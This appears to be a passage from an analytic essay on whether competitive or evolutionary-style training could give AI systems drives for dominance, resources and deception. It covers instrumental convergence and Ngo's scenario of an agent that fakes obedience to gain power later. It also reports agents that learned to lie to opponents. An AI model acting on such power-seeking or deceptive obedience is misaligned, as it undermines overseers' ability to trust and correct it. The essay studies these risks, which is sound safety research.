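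Zador and LeCun made a similar argument in their Scientific American essay and supported it with examples from other animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, but males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate with receptive females. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either, while males sometimes fight over access to females. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking is more closely tied to testosterone than to intelligence.

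Their examples are good evidence that intelligence alone does not produce a desire to dominate. Male and female elephants presumably differ little in intelligence, yet they treat rivals very differently. The examples also suggest that competition matters, since the males fight over something that only the winners get. Testosterone helps produce this behaviour in males, and competition for mates explains why evolution would have favoured it. An AI system has no testosterone, but training could reward it for winning a similar contest.

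Zador and LeCun's claim that AI systems never went through natural selection is therefore less reassuring for systems trained through competition. Capture the Flag agents went through a form of selection in which winners passed on their internal rewards. Zador and LeCun could reply that this selection was much narrower than human evolution. It acted on rewards for 13 kinds of event in a single game, whereas humans evolved while competing over food, mates, allies and reputation in many environments. The table supports that reply for all the experiments covered here, but the reply would not apply to every way that developers might train AI systems in future.

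The argument from evolutionary history also doesn't address "instrumental convergence", the idea that self-preservation and power are useful for almost any goal. Quillette's *Why AI is not about to go feral* (2026) observes that most people who imagine selfish, dominant AI systems rely on this idea. An AI system that sought power because it was useful would not need an inherited desire for it. Pinker, Zador and LeCun have a stronger case when they deny that such a desire comes with intelligence than when they conclude that an AI system would have no reason to seek power.

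### The argument from competition

Hammond and colleagues think it plausible that evolution favoured aggression, vengefulness, selfishness and deception in humans, and suggest that competitive training could do the same in AI systems. They see the greatest danger where training selects agents by relative performance, or where agents have opposed goals, such as controlling a limited resource. Such a disposition could affect how an agent pursued many different goals. For example, two agents both told to buy a house might negotiate quite differently if one was spiteful.

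They separate dispositions from capabilities. They can cite hide-and-seek, in which competition produced new skills, as evidence about capabilities, but they rely mainly on theory and an analogy with evolution for their claims about dispositions. Their own account also limits that analogy, since they liken training by gradual weight changes to the development of one organism, and liken only developers' and users' choices about which models to keep to natural selection.

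On that comparison, an agent in Gathering is more like an animal that learns to fight during its life than a species that evolves to be aggressive. Zador and LeCun could therefore argue that even fierce competition in training leaves out the process that gave humans their drives. Hammond and colleagues' best reply is that AI systems can change without genes having to spread. Each update can alter any part of a network, including whatever determines its inclinations, and the altered network plays the next game. Anderson and colleagues' suggestion that people could learn to want status because of its rewards would support this reply.

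An experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, which Hammond and colleagues describe, suggests that copying winners does not always favour selfishness. Groups of language-model agents played a repeated social dilemma, and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Agents running Claude kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. GPT-4 agents began at about 70% and declined, while Gemini agents often cooperated less than 60% of the time. These models are now old, and the experiment passed on strategies without changing any model's weights. Still, selection in the same game led to different results for different models.

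### Could a desire for resources survive later training?

In *Multi-agent safety*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2020) describes more precisely how competition could make an AI system want resources. He imagines agents that compete for food in a complex simulated world. To get more food, they might learn to work out the physics of their world, invent new ways of communicating or form coalitions. Developers would want these general skills and would use the food only to make the agents compete.

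Ngo worries that the agents would also acquire motivations that were useful in almost every situation they met. His main examples are gathering resources and building coalitions. Developers would then train an agent much more briefly for a real job, such as running a company without keeping the company's resources for itself. This training could remove the agent's desire for resources, but the agent could also keep the desire and work out that obedience was the best way to gain power later. Ngo considers the second outcome more likely because it requires only one extra inference, while the first requires undoing what a very long period of training had repeatedly reinforced.

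Ngo points out that this argument differs from instrumental convergence, because it concerns how training gives an agent a goal rather than what the agent will do once it has one. The argument depends heavily on the variety of settings. Resources have to be useful in almost all of them, or agents would do better with narrower tactics.

None of the experiments in the table tests the whole argument. The agents in Gathering probably could not plan a deception even if they valued resources. The hide-and-seek agents learned more complex skills, but in only one game, and the later tests measured only skills. The argument would apply best to a capable system that had competed over resources in many different worlds before its developers trained it to be helpful.

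The language models discussed earlier learned in a different order. They spent most of their training on human writing, and any competition came later and usually lasted only a few hundred updates. By Ngo's reasoning, this short period would be unlikely to replace motivations that the earlier training had firmly established. Piche and colleagues' models did quickly become greedy in sharing games, but that could have been a change of tactics, and no one tested whether they became greedy elsewhere. By the same reasoning, however, it would be hard for a short period of safety training to remove a desire for power that a model had already acquired from human writing.

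Ngo suggests putting human instructions into the competitive world, with large rewards for obeying them. The instructions should often conflict with what the agents already want, so that only obedience reliably leads to reward. In the comments, a reader objected that agents might still obey only as a means to their existing goals. Ngo agreed that this was a concern but hoped that starting earlier would help. His proposal might begin 20% of the way through training, whereas training for a particular job would begin at 99%, so obedience would have much longer to become a motivation of its own.

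In *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* (2021), Ngo lists the claim that multi-agent training is one of the most dangerous ways to build artificial general intelligence, though he does not believe all eight claims are true as stated. He thinks competition may have driven humans to develop deception, manipulation and the hunger for power. One reader pointed out that honesty also evolved through interaction between people. Another replied that honesty spread because groups had ways to punish lying, and doubted that AI systems would face the same pressure. The experiments give some support to both readers. Selection made agents more generous when cooperators played together, but agents rewarded only for their own points learned to lie to an opponent that believed them.

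### Training as domestication

Training differs considerably from evolution in the wild because developers choose what it rewards. *The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, compares AI development to domestication, in which people breed animals for traits such as docility. The paper responds to Hendrycks (2023), who argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that market competition will favour selfish AI systems, but the comparison is also useful for understanding training.

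Boudry and Friederich treat natural selection as a matter of degree. A process is less Darwinian if intelligent designers direct it, if changes come in large planned steps, or if separate lineages freely share improvements. On this view, even a fierce contest need not favour aggression, because the people running it can reward other qualities, such as obedience in a contest between sheepdogs.

But people have also bred dogs and cockerels to fight. Directed selection produces gentle animals only if the breeder selects for gentleness, and a developer who copies the agents that beat the most opponents is selecting for success in conflict. In the Capture the Flag method, the designers chose winning as the criterion, but chance also played a part, and nobody decided that agents should value tagging twice as much.

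Domestication is therefore most reassuring when developers check which traits they are selecting besides skill. A breeder can see when a dog bites people and stop breeding from it. A developer could likewise test trained agents in games where taking resources or harming rivals brought no advantage, and refuse to copy those that did either anyway. Boudry and Friederich themselves accept that superintelligent AI systems would be very dangerous if they reproduced without human supervision and competed in a truly Darwinian way, because nobody would be choosing which traits to keep.
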